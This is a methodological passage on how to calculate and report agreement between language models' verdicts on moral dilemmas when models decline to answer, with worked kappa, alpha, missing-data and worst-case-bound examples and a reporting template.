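A model that passed all four tests would abstain in a stable way that depends on the facts of the case. That would distinguish its abstentions from keyword refusals, but would not show that it has an attitude of any kind. On Friedman's account, suspending judgement requires an attitude that represents one's indecision. A model trained on texts by people who abstain thoughtfully might reproduce the pattern without having such an attitude. A developer could also train a model to pass these particular tests. Similarly, Bhattacharyya and colleagues use self-ratings to predict performance without claiming that the ratings reflect real self-monitoring.

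Failing the tests wouldn't prove that an attitude is absent either. Friedman describes someone who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to know whether they exist. When NASA announces proof that they do, he may find the evidence compelling and still take time to give up his agnosticism. Until he does, he is still suspending judgement, though unreasonably. The tests measure whether an abstention responds to reasons, and people's abstentions sometimes don't.

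## Calculating and reporting agreement when answers are missing

When a model withholds a verdict, for whatever reason, the researcher has to decide how to count the missing answer when calculating agreement. An invented example shows how much this decision can change the agreement figure. Models A and B receive 100 dilemmas, each with a yes/no question, such as whether the hospital should override the patient's refusal, and either model may decline to answer.

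| | B: yes | B: no | B: no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 30 | 3 | 15 | 48 |
| A: no | 3 | 24 | 10 | 37 |
| A: no verdict | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 29 | 35 | 100 |

A's coverage is 85 per cent and B's is 65 per cent. Both models answer 60 of the dilemmas. They give the same verdict on 54 of those and contradict each other on the other six.

### Three agreement figures from one table

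The simplest method is to drop every dilemma on which either model gave no verdict. That leaves 60 dilemmas, and the models agree on 54 of them, or 90 per cent. Treating "no verdict" as a third answer keeps all 100 dilemmas and adds ten matches where both models refused, which gives 64 per cent. Counting every non-answer as a disagreement gives 54 per cent.

Some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

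κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The expected agreement comes from how often each model gives each answer. On the 60 shared dilemmas, both models say yes 33 times (55 per cent) and no 27 times (45 per cent). Two unrelated models with these rates would match on

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

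of the dilemmas, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.80

With three categories, the rates come from the totals in the table. The expected agreement is

0.48 × 0.36 + 0.37 × 0.29 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.333

and kappa is (0.64 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.46.

| Treatment of non-answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the dilemma | 54 of 60 (90%) | 0.80 |
| Count as a third category | 64 of 100 (64%) | 0.46 |
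| Count as disagreement | 54 of 100 (54%) | – |

The last row has no kappa because kappa can't be calculated with two identical entries counted as a mismatch. Many studies describe kappa in words using the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.46 is "moderate". The difference comes entirely from how non-answers are treated.

The 64 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Two models that answer all 100 dilemmas and contradict each other on 36 would get the same score, despite having six times as many moral conflicts as A and B.

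Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check whether 100 edits to Reddit posts had changed the intended feature. One person said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98 per cent of the edits. The agreement expected by chance was also 98 per cent, so kappa was zero. Researchers should therefore always publish the counts as well as kappa.

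### What Krippendorff's alpha does with blanks

Krippendorff's alpha, used in the section on coding to compare human coders, can be calculated from a table with gaps, but it does not fully solve the problem of non-answers. Alpha compares pairs of answers to the same item, so the researcher first has to remove every item with fewer than two answers, as Real Statistics' *Krippendorff's Alpha Basic Concepts* explains.

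With only two models, that removes every dilemma that either of them declined. Alpha for A and B uses the same 60 dilemmas as kappa did. The observed disagreement is 6 / 60 = 0.10. The 60 pairs contain 120 answers, 66 of them yes and 54 no, so the expected disagreement is

2 × 66 × 54 / (120 × 119) = 0.499

and alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.499 = 0.80. Leaving the non-answers blank has the same effect as dropping them.

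With more than two models, alpha keeps a dilemma that some of them declined, but it weights each dilemma by the number of answers it receives, so dilemmas with refusals count less. Suppose five models all answer 50 easy dilemmas, on which pairs agree 95 per cent of the time, while only two models answer each of 50 hard ones, on which pairs agree 60 per cent of the time. If all five had answered everything, average agreement would be 77.5 per cent. Alpha's observed disagreement corresponds to a higher figure, 85 per cent agreement, because the easy dilemmas supply 250 of the 350 answers. Pooling all the available pairs overstates agreement even more, at 91.8 per cent, because each easy dilemma supplies ten pairs and each hard one only one.

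### Three kinds of missing data

Whether it is safe to drop non-answers depends on why they are missing. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*.

Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the dilemmas or the verdicts. A server that fails on one request in 20, regardless of its content, produces such gaps. Excluding the missing answers shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the agreement figure.

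Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on what the researcher has recorded. Suppose a model declines half of all medical dilemmas and no others, and which medical ones it declines is unrelated to what it would have answered. The shared dilemmas then include too few medical ones, but they are typical of the ones it declined, so the researcher can correct the imbalance.

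Data are missing not at random if, even among cases that match on everything recorded, the chance that a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been. For example, a model might decline to answer whenever its verdict would be unpopular. Reweighting the recorded answers cannot be relied on to fix this, because the missing verdicts differ from the ones the model gave in otherwise similar cases.

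Missing answers can be easier to correct for when they come from a crude keyword filter than when they come from considered abstention, because the researcher can record whether the keyword appears in the dilemma. If a model abstains because it rates the reasons as evenly balanced, the cause of the missing answer is closely tied to the verdict it would have given.

The recorded answers allow only a partial check. When both models answer, A answers yes in 55 per cent of cases. When B declines and A answers, A answers yes in 15 of 25 cases, or 60 per cent. B's refusals therefore seem to have little connection with A's verdicts, but the comparison doesn't show what B would have answered. The same table can arise whether the data are missing at random or missing not at random.

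### How missing hard dilemmas inflate agreement

Models may decline hard dilemmas more often than easy ones, and hard dilemmas are also where they are likely to disagree. Suppose a study has 50 easy dilemmas, on which two models would agree 95 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which they would agree 60 per cent of the time. If both models answered everything, agreement would be

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

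Now suppose both answer all the easy dilemmas but only ten of the hard ones, and that these ten are typical. On average, they would match on 47.5 easy dilemmas and six hard ones, so the observed agreement would be 53.5 / 60 = 89.2 per cent. Nearly 12 points of that come from which dilemmas they answered. A and B also share 60 dilemmas and agree on 90 per cent of them, so their figure could be too high by the same amount.

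This can also distort comparisons between pairs of models. A second pair that agreed exactly as often as the first on each kind of dilemma but answered all 100 would score 77.5 per cent. It would appear to disagree more, although the only difference is that its models decline less often. To rank pairs by agreement, a researcher can restrict every pair to the dilemmas that all the models answered. But one model that declines often can then shrink the set for every pair, and the remaining dilemmas will probably be easy.

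In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) used simulations to compare several ways of calculating kappa when ratings are missing. They report that treating a missing rating as a regular category often gave a heavily biased estimate of the complete-data kappa. They recommend dropping items with missing ratings instead, whether the ratings are missing completely at random or missing not at random.

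That recommendation seems to conflict with the example above, but their simulations covered only one form of non-random missingness, and how well dropping items works depends on the form. It fails when the missing answers are mainly on items where the raters would have disagreed. The finding is still a good reason not to use the three-category kappa of 0.46 to estimate how much A and B would agree if both always answered.

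### Weighting by difficulty

If the researcher knows which dilemmas are hard, weighting can restore the balance. In the example, ten shared hard dilemmas have to represent 50, so each counts five times:

(50 × 95% + 5 × 10 × 60%) / 100 = 77.5%

Weighting recovers the true figure here only because the ten answered dilemmas are typical of the hard ones. Suppose instead that the models answered the ten easiest hard dilemmas and agreed on 80 per cent of them, but would have agreed on only 55 per cent of the other 40. Average agreement on the hard dilemmas is still 60 per cent, so the true figure is still 77.5 per cent. But the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5 per cent, so most of the error remains.

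Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because ten dilemmas now determine half of it. The margin of error in the original example is roughly 15 points either way, so a researcher might report 77.5 per cent with an interval from about 62 to 93.

The difficulty labels should come from a source other than the models' agreement. Scherrer and colleagues labelled each dilemma as having low or high ambiguity before comparing models, and human annotators confirmed the low-ambiguity cases. Russo and colleagues measured how much people agreed about each Reddit conflict, from an even split to full consensus. Models matched the human distribution well when consensus was above 90 per cent. Near an even split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Human consensus is therefore a promising label, although it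 may predict how well models match each other less accurately than how well they match people.

Using the models' own disagreement as the label causes problems, as one experiment shows. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different companies, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off or at its minimum, alpha was 0.78. All five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08.

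The experiment shows that a few disputed dilemmas can account for all the disagreement. If the models had declined exactly these 21, their agreement would have been 100 per cent. But the low alpha is partly a result of selecting scenarios on which the models split. When five models split on a yes/no question, at most six of the ten pairs of models can agree, so alpha on such scenarios can't rise much above 0.2 if yes and no are about equally common.

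Average agreement on the 21 scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs out of ten with reasoning on, but researchers should be cautious about crediting reasoning for the improvement. Madur chose these scenarios because they showed disagreement in the first measurement, so any second measurement would tend to show some rise. Across all 100 scenarios, alpha hardly changed.

Another approach is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values predicted from the recorded data and combines the results. *Can an Internet-Based Health Risk Assessment Highlight Problems of Heart Disease Risk Factor Awareness?* compared it with dropping incomplete records. For cholesterol levels, where much of the data was missing, imputation gave more conservative agreement figures. A researcher could predict B's missing verdicts from its verdicts on related dilemmas. Like weighting, this assumes the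 dilemmas B declined resemble the ones it answered.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report what the data establish without assuming anything about the missing values. The researcher calculates the result twice, first filling them in the least favourable way and then in the most favourable.

A and B both gave a verdict on 60 dilemmas and matched on 54. If they would have disagreed on all the other 40, agreement would be 54 per cent. If they would have agreed on all 40, it would be 94 per cent. In general, if c is the share of dilemmas both models answered and p is their agreement on those dilemmas, then

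lowest agreement = c × p

highest agreement = c × p + (1 − c)

The bounds always differ by the share of dilemmas on which at least one model gave no verdict, which is 40 percentage points here. Kappa could lie anywhere between 0.08 and 0.88. In the example with easy and hard dilemmas, the bounds are 53.5 and 93.5 per cent, and the true agreement of 77.5 per cent lies between them.

These bounds apply to the yes or no that each model would give under a prompt that got it to answer. The researcher has to specify that prompt, since a forced-choice prompt and a fuller description of the dilemma may produce different verdicts. The bounds also assume that the 60 recorded verdicts would stay the same under the new prompt. They shouldn't be read as limits on how far the models "really" agree.

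Reporting bounds could have prevented the footbridge results in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* from being mistaken for evidence of agreement. The 86 per cent match between o3-mini and GPT-4o under the original wording rested on so few verdicts that the true agreement rate could have been anywhere between roughly 12 and 98 per cent. When both models always answered, the match rate fell to 29 per cent.

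Researchers can narrow the bounds with assumptions, as long as they state them. If A and B would agree no more often on the missing dilemmas than on the shared ones, the upper bound falls to 54 + 0.9 × 40 = 90 per cent. That assumption is plausible if models mostly decline hard cases. If A and B would also agree on at least half of the missing dilemmas, the lower bound rises to 74 per cent. This second assumption is riskier, because two models with opposite leanings on the topics they decline could agree on far fewer than half.

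### Reporting verdicts and abstentions separately

A single agreement figure combines how often the models give the same verdict with how often they decline the same dilemmas. These rates can vary independently, so it's clearer to report them separately.

The first part covers the 60 dilemmas that both models answered. The models agree on 90 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.80. The second part covers all 100 dilemmas and ignores what the verdicts were.

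| | B answers | B declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| A declines | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A and B either both answer or both decline on 70 of the dilemmas. The agreement expected by chance is 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.605, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) = 0.24. The models give similar verdicts when both answer, but have only a weak tendency to decline the same dilemmas.

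The kappa of 0.24 is low partly because B declines much more often than A. Even if B declined every dilemma that A declined, they would make the same choice about whether to answer on only 80 dilemmas, and kappa would be 0.49. B actually declines ten of the 15 dilemmas that A declines, when about five would be expected by chance. As with the professional-code requests in *TenetBench*, this suggests that the models partly share an ordering of the dilemmas but have different thresholds for declining, although a complete overlap would have been much stronger evidence.

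Kappa for the second part becomes unstable when almost every reply contains a verdict, for the same reason as it did for the edited Reddit posts. If each model declines two dilemmas out of 100, kappa is about zero when they decline none in common and about 0.5 when they decline one in common. The four counts are then more informative than kappa.

The two-part report makes the selection problem visible but doesn't solve it. The verdict kappa still describes only the dilemmas that both models answered, though readers who see that it was calculated from 60 of 100 dilemmas can ask about the other 40.

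### Missing data or a category

Whether a non-answer is missing data depends on the research question. A refusal is missing data in a study of whether two models would give the same verdict when pressed, because the verdict is unobserved. But if the researcher wants to know whether a user would get the same kind of reply from both models, the refusal is itself a reply, and leaving it out would misdescribe what the user sees.

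How to treat a missing answer also depends on its cause. Researchers should treat a format failure or a server error as missing data and repeat the request. A block by a provider's filter is missing data in a study of the models' values, but belongs in its own category in a study of the products people use. An abstention that passes the tests in the previous section should probably be a category too, because it depends on the facts of the case. When the cause is unknown, researchers can use the two-part report, which doesn't require them to choose between missing data and a separate category.

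"Both are permissible" is a verdict, so it needs its own row and column in the verdict table. If one model answers "yes" and the other answers "both are permissible", the pair counts as a disagreement between two answers. If the format omits that option, the researcher may have caused some of the missing answers. De Raadt notes in *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data* that raters may choose not to rate something because the right category is missing or they don't fully understand it. Adding the missing option is better than any statistical correction for these gaps.

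Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. *Validation of the Equine Behaviour Assessment and Research Questionnaire (E-BARQ)*, a study of a survey for horse owners, keeps "not applicable" and "not observed" as responses but treats skipped questions as missing. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* separates ratings that researchers lost from ratings they never requested. Similarly, if a researcher never sent a dilemma to one model, the missing answer shouldn't lower that model's coverage, because it isn't evidence about the model's willingness to answer.

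*An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* reports agreement between medical assessors both with and without the cases they called "unassessable". Comparisons of moral judgments between models could sensibly do the same. But the study also classes a case as "extreme disagreement" when one assessor reaches a conclusion and the other calls it unassessable. That label would be too strong for moral dilemmas, because an answer of "I don't know" doesn't contradict another model's verdict.

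### How published studies treat non-answers

Published studies of models' moral judgements handle non-answers in several ways. Earlier sections did not cover two of these studies. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models' ethical judgements with the majority view of human annotators. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how acceptable models find various actions across nine languages.

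| Study | Treatment of non-answers |
|---|---|
| Elkins and Chun | Drop unreadable replies, and models below 80% compliance |
| Madur | Drops failed or unreadable calls, 1.2% of the total |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Calculates agreement on valid items only |
| *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* | Drops empty replies, flags refusal rates above 20% and averages what remains |
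| *Mind the Gap* | Drops neutral answers, and models above 99% neutral from its correlations |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Drop invalid answers, and enter 0.5 where a question form gets no valid answer |
| *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* | Compares only the probabilities of the two actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score replies from 0 to 6 for each value, and count refusals separately |
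| Russo and colleagues | Drop three of the five human verdicts and ask models for a binary one |
| *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* | Keeps non-answers in the total as separate categories |

Dropping non-answers does little harm when there are few of them. Madur lost 37 of 3,000 calls, and even the worst-case assumption about the missing replies would hardly change the overall result. An 80 per cent threshold offers much less protection. Two models that each answer 80 dilemmas out of 100 may have answered only 60 of the same ones, which would leave the bounds on their agreement 40 points apart, as for A and B. This problem didn't arise in the main experiment by Elkins and Chun, because all 16 models gave usable answers on all 14 dilemmas.

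Missing answers can be rare overall but concentrated in one model. In the nine-language study, 79 of 42,090 observations (0.19 per cent) were empty, and all 79 came from Claude. GPT-4o also refused some of the Mandarin and Japanese vignettes, and DeepSeek refused some of the Mandarin ones. The study averaged the remaining ratings, so the averages for different languages may include different mixes of models. Suppose three models would rate an action 2, 4 and 6 in both English and Mandarin. If the third model refuses in Mandarin, the Mandarin average is 3 instead of 4, and the languages seem to differ although no model changed its rating.

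Entering 0.5 for a missing answer makes a refusal look like indecision. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms. If a model always chose the same action in three forms and refused in the other three, it would average 0.75, the same as a model that answered every form and chose that action three-quarters of the time. Two models that refused a dilemma in all six forms would both get 0.5 and appear equally undecided. The researchers reduced the problem by telling models not to say they couldn't answer moral questions.

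*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* scores the rule-following action by dividing its probability by the combined probability of both actions. Suppose a model gives the rule-following action a probability of 0.02 and the other action 0.01, with the remaining 0.97 on words that would begin a refusal. The score is 67 per cent. A model with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 would get practically the same score, although it would nearly always answer. Publishing the combined probability alongside the score would show the difference.

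Zhang and colleagues' approach has the opposite problem. They place replies on a scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it, and measure disagreement by the spread of the scores. A refusal can therefore be scored as a position on the value. This makes sense if refusing a request puts one value above another, but not if an external filter blocked the request. They also count refusals separately, which helps readers tell which disagreements may be due to refusals.

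### Repeated runs

Many studies ask each question several times, and a model may answer in some runs and decline in others. Using only the most common verdict hides this variation. Suppose that on one dilemma model A answers yes in 60 per cent of runs and declines in 40 per cent, while model B answers yes in 80 per cent and no in 20 per cent. The most common verdict is yes for both models, so they count as fully agreeing.

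It is better to divide the dilemma between the cells of the joint table. Because the runs are separate conversations, the share in each cell is the product of the two models' rates:

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| A: no verdict | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Adding these tables over all dilemmas gives a joint table of fractional counts, and all the earlier formulas apply to it. Agreement calculated this way is lower than agreement between majority verdicts if the models' answers vary from run to run.

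### Uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas

More runs give a more precise estimate for the dilemmas in the study, but not for moral dilemmas in general. For a general claim, the sample size is the number of dilemmas. A bootstrap can measure the uncertainty that comes from using a limited sample of dilemmas. The researcher draws 100 dilemmas at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping both models' replies to each dilemma together, then recalculates the agreement figures. The researcher does this 1,000 or more times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

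For A and B, this gives a verdict kappa of 0.80, with an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.93. The kappa for whether to answer is 0.24, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.42. Uncertainty about the missing verdicts is separate, and adding more dilemmas won't reduce it. Combining both kinds of uncertainty widens the range for agreement from 54–94 per cent to about 44–98 per cent.

Elkins and Chun's results show how wide such intervals can be when a study uses few dilemmas. They measured how far a model's endorsement rate varied across four wordings. The result for GPT-5.2 was 0.37, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.62. They planned to collect 1,680 replies from that model, but on only 14 dilemmas.

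Different versions of the same dilemma must stay together when the researcher resamples. Madur's 100 scenarios cover only 70 distinct situations, because ten situations appear in two wordings and another ten appear with three sets of demographic details. Madur resampled the 100 scenarios individually, so the published interval for alpha, 0.70 to 0.86, is probably somewhat too narrow.

### A reporting template

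The following template uses the figures for A and B. The results for the second format are invented too.

| Item | Entry for A and B |
|---|---|
| Coverage of each model | A 85%, B 65%, with refusals, non-verdicts and format failures listed separately |
| Joint table | All nine counts, including the ten dilemmas both declined |
| Agreement on verdicts | 54 of 60 (90%), kappa 0.80, interval 0.63 to 0.93 |
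| Agreement on whether to answer | 70 of 100, kappa 0.24, interval 0.06 to 0.42 |
| Bounds | 54% to 94%, for the verdicts a stated forced-choice prompt would produce |
| Second response format | Forced choice on the other 40 dilemmas: both answered 30 and matched on 18 |
| Human baseline | The same figures for pairs of people who had the same options |
| Uncertainty | Number of dilemmas, number of bootstrap draws, and which versions stayed together |

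The second format adds 18 matches and leaves ten dilemmas with answers still missing, which narrows the bounds for agreement on forced verdicts to 72 and 82 per cent. This assumes that the original 60 verdicts would be the same in the new format, which the researcher should test by repeating some of those dilemmas in that format. The forced answers stay in a separate column, and the verdict kappa remains 0.80.

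The human baseline needs to give people the same wording and ways to abstain as the models. If people could choose "it depends" but models had to pick a side, differences in format would look like differences in moral judgement. The baseline should also compare individual people with each other, not only models with the majority view. On a dilemma that divides people 60 to 40, two people chosen at random agree 52 per cent of the time, so a similarly low rate of agreement between two models wouldn't be unusual.

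In a one-sentence summary, counts are safer than a percentage, as in "Both models answered 60 of the 100 dilemmas and gave the same verdict on 54."
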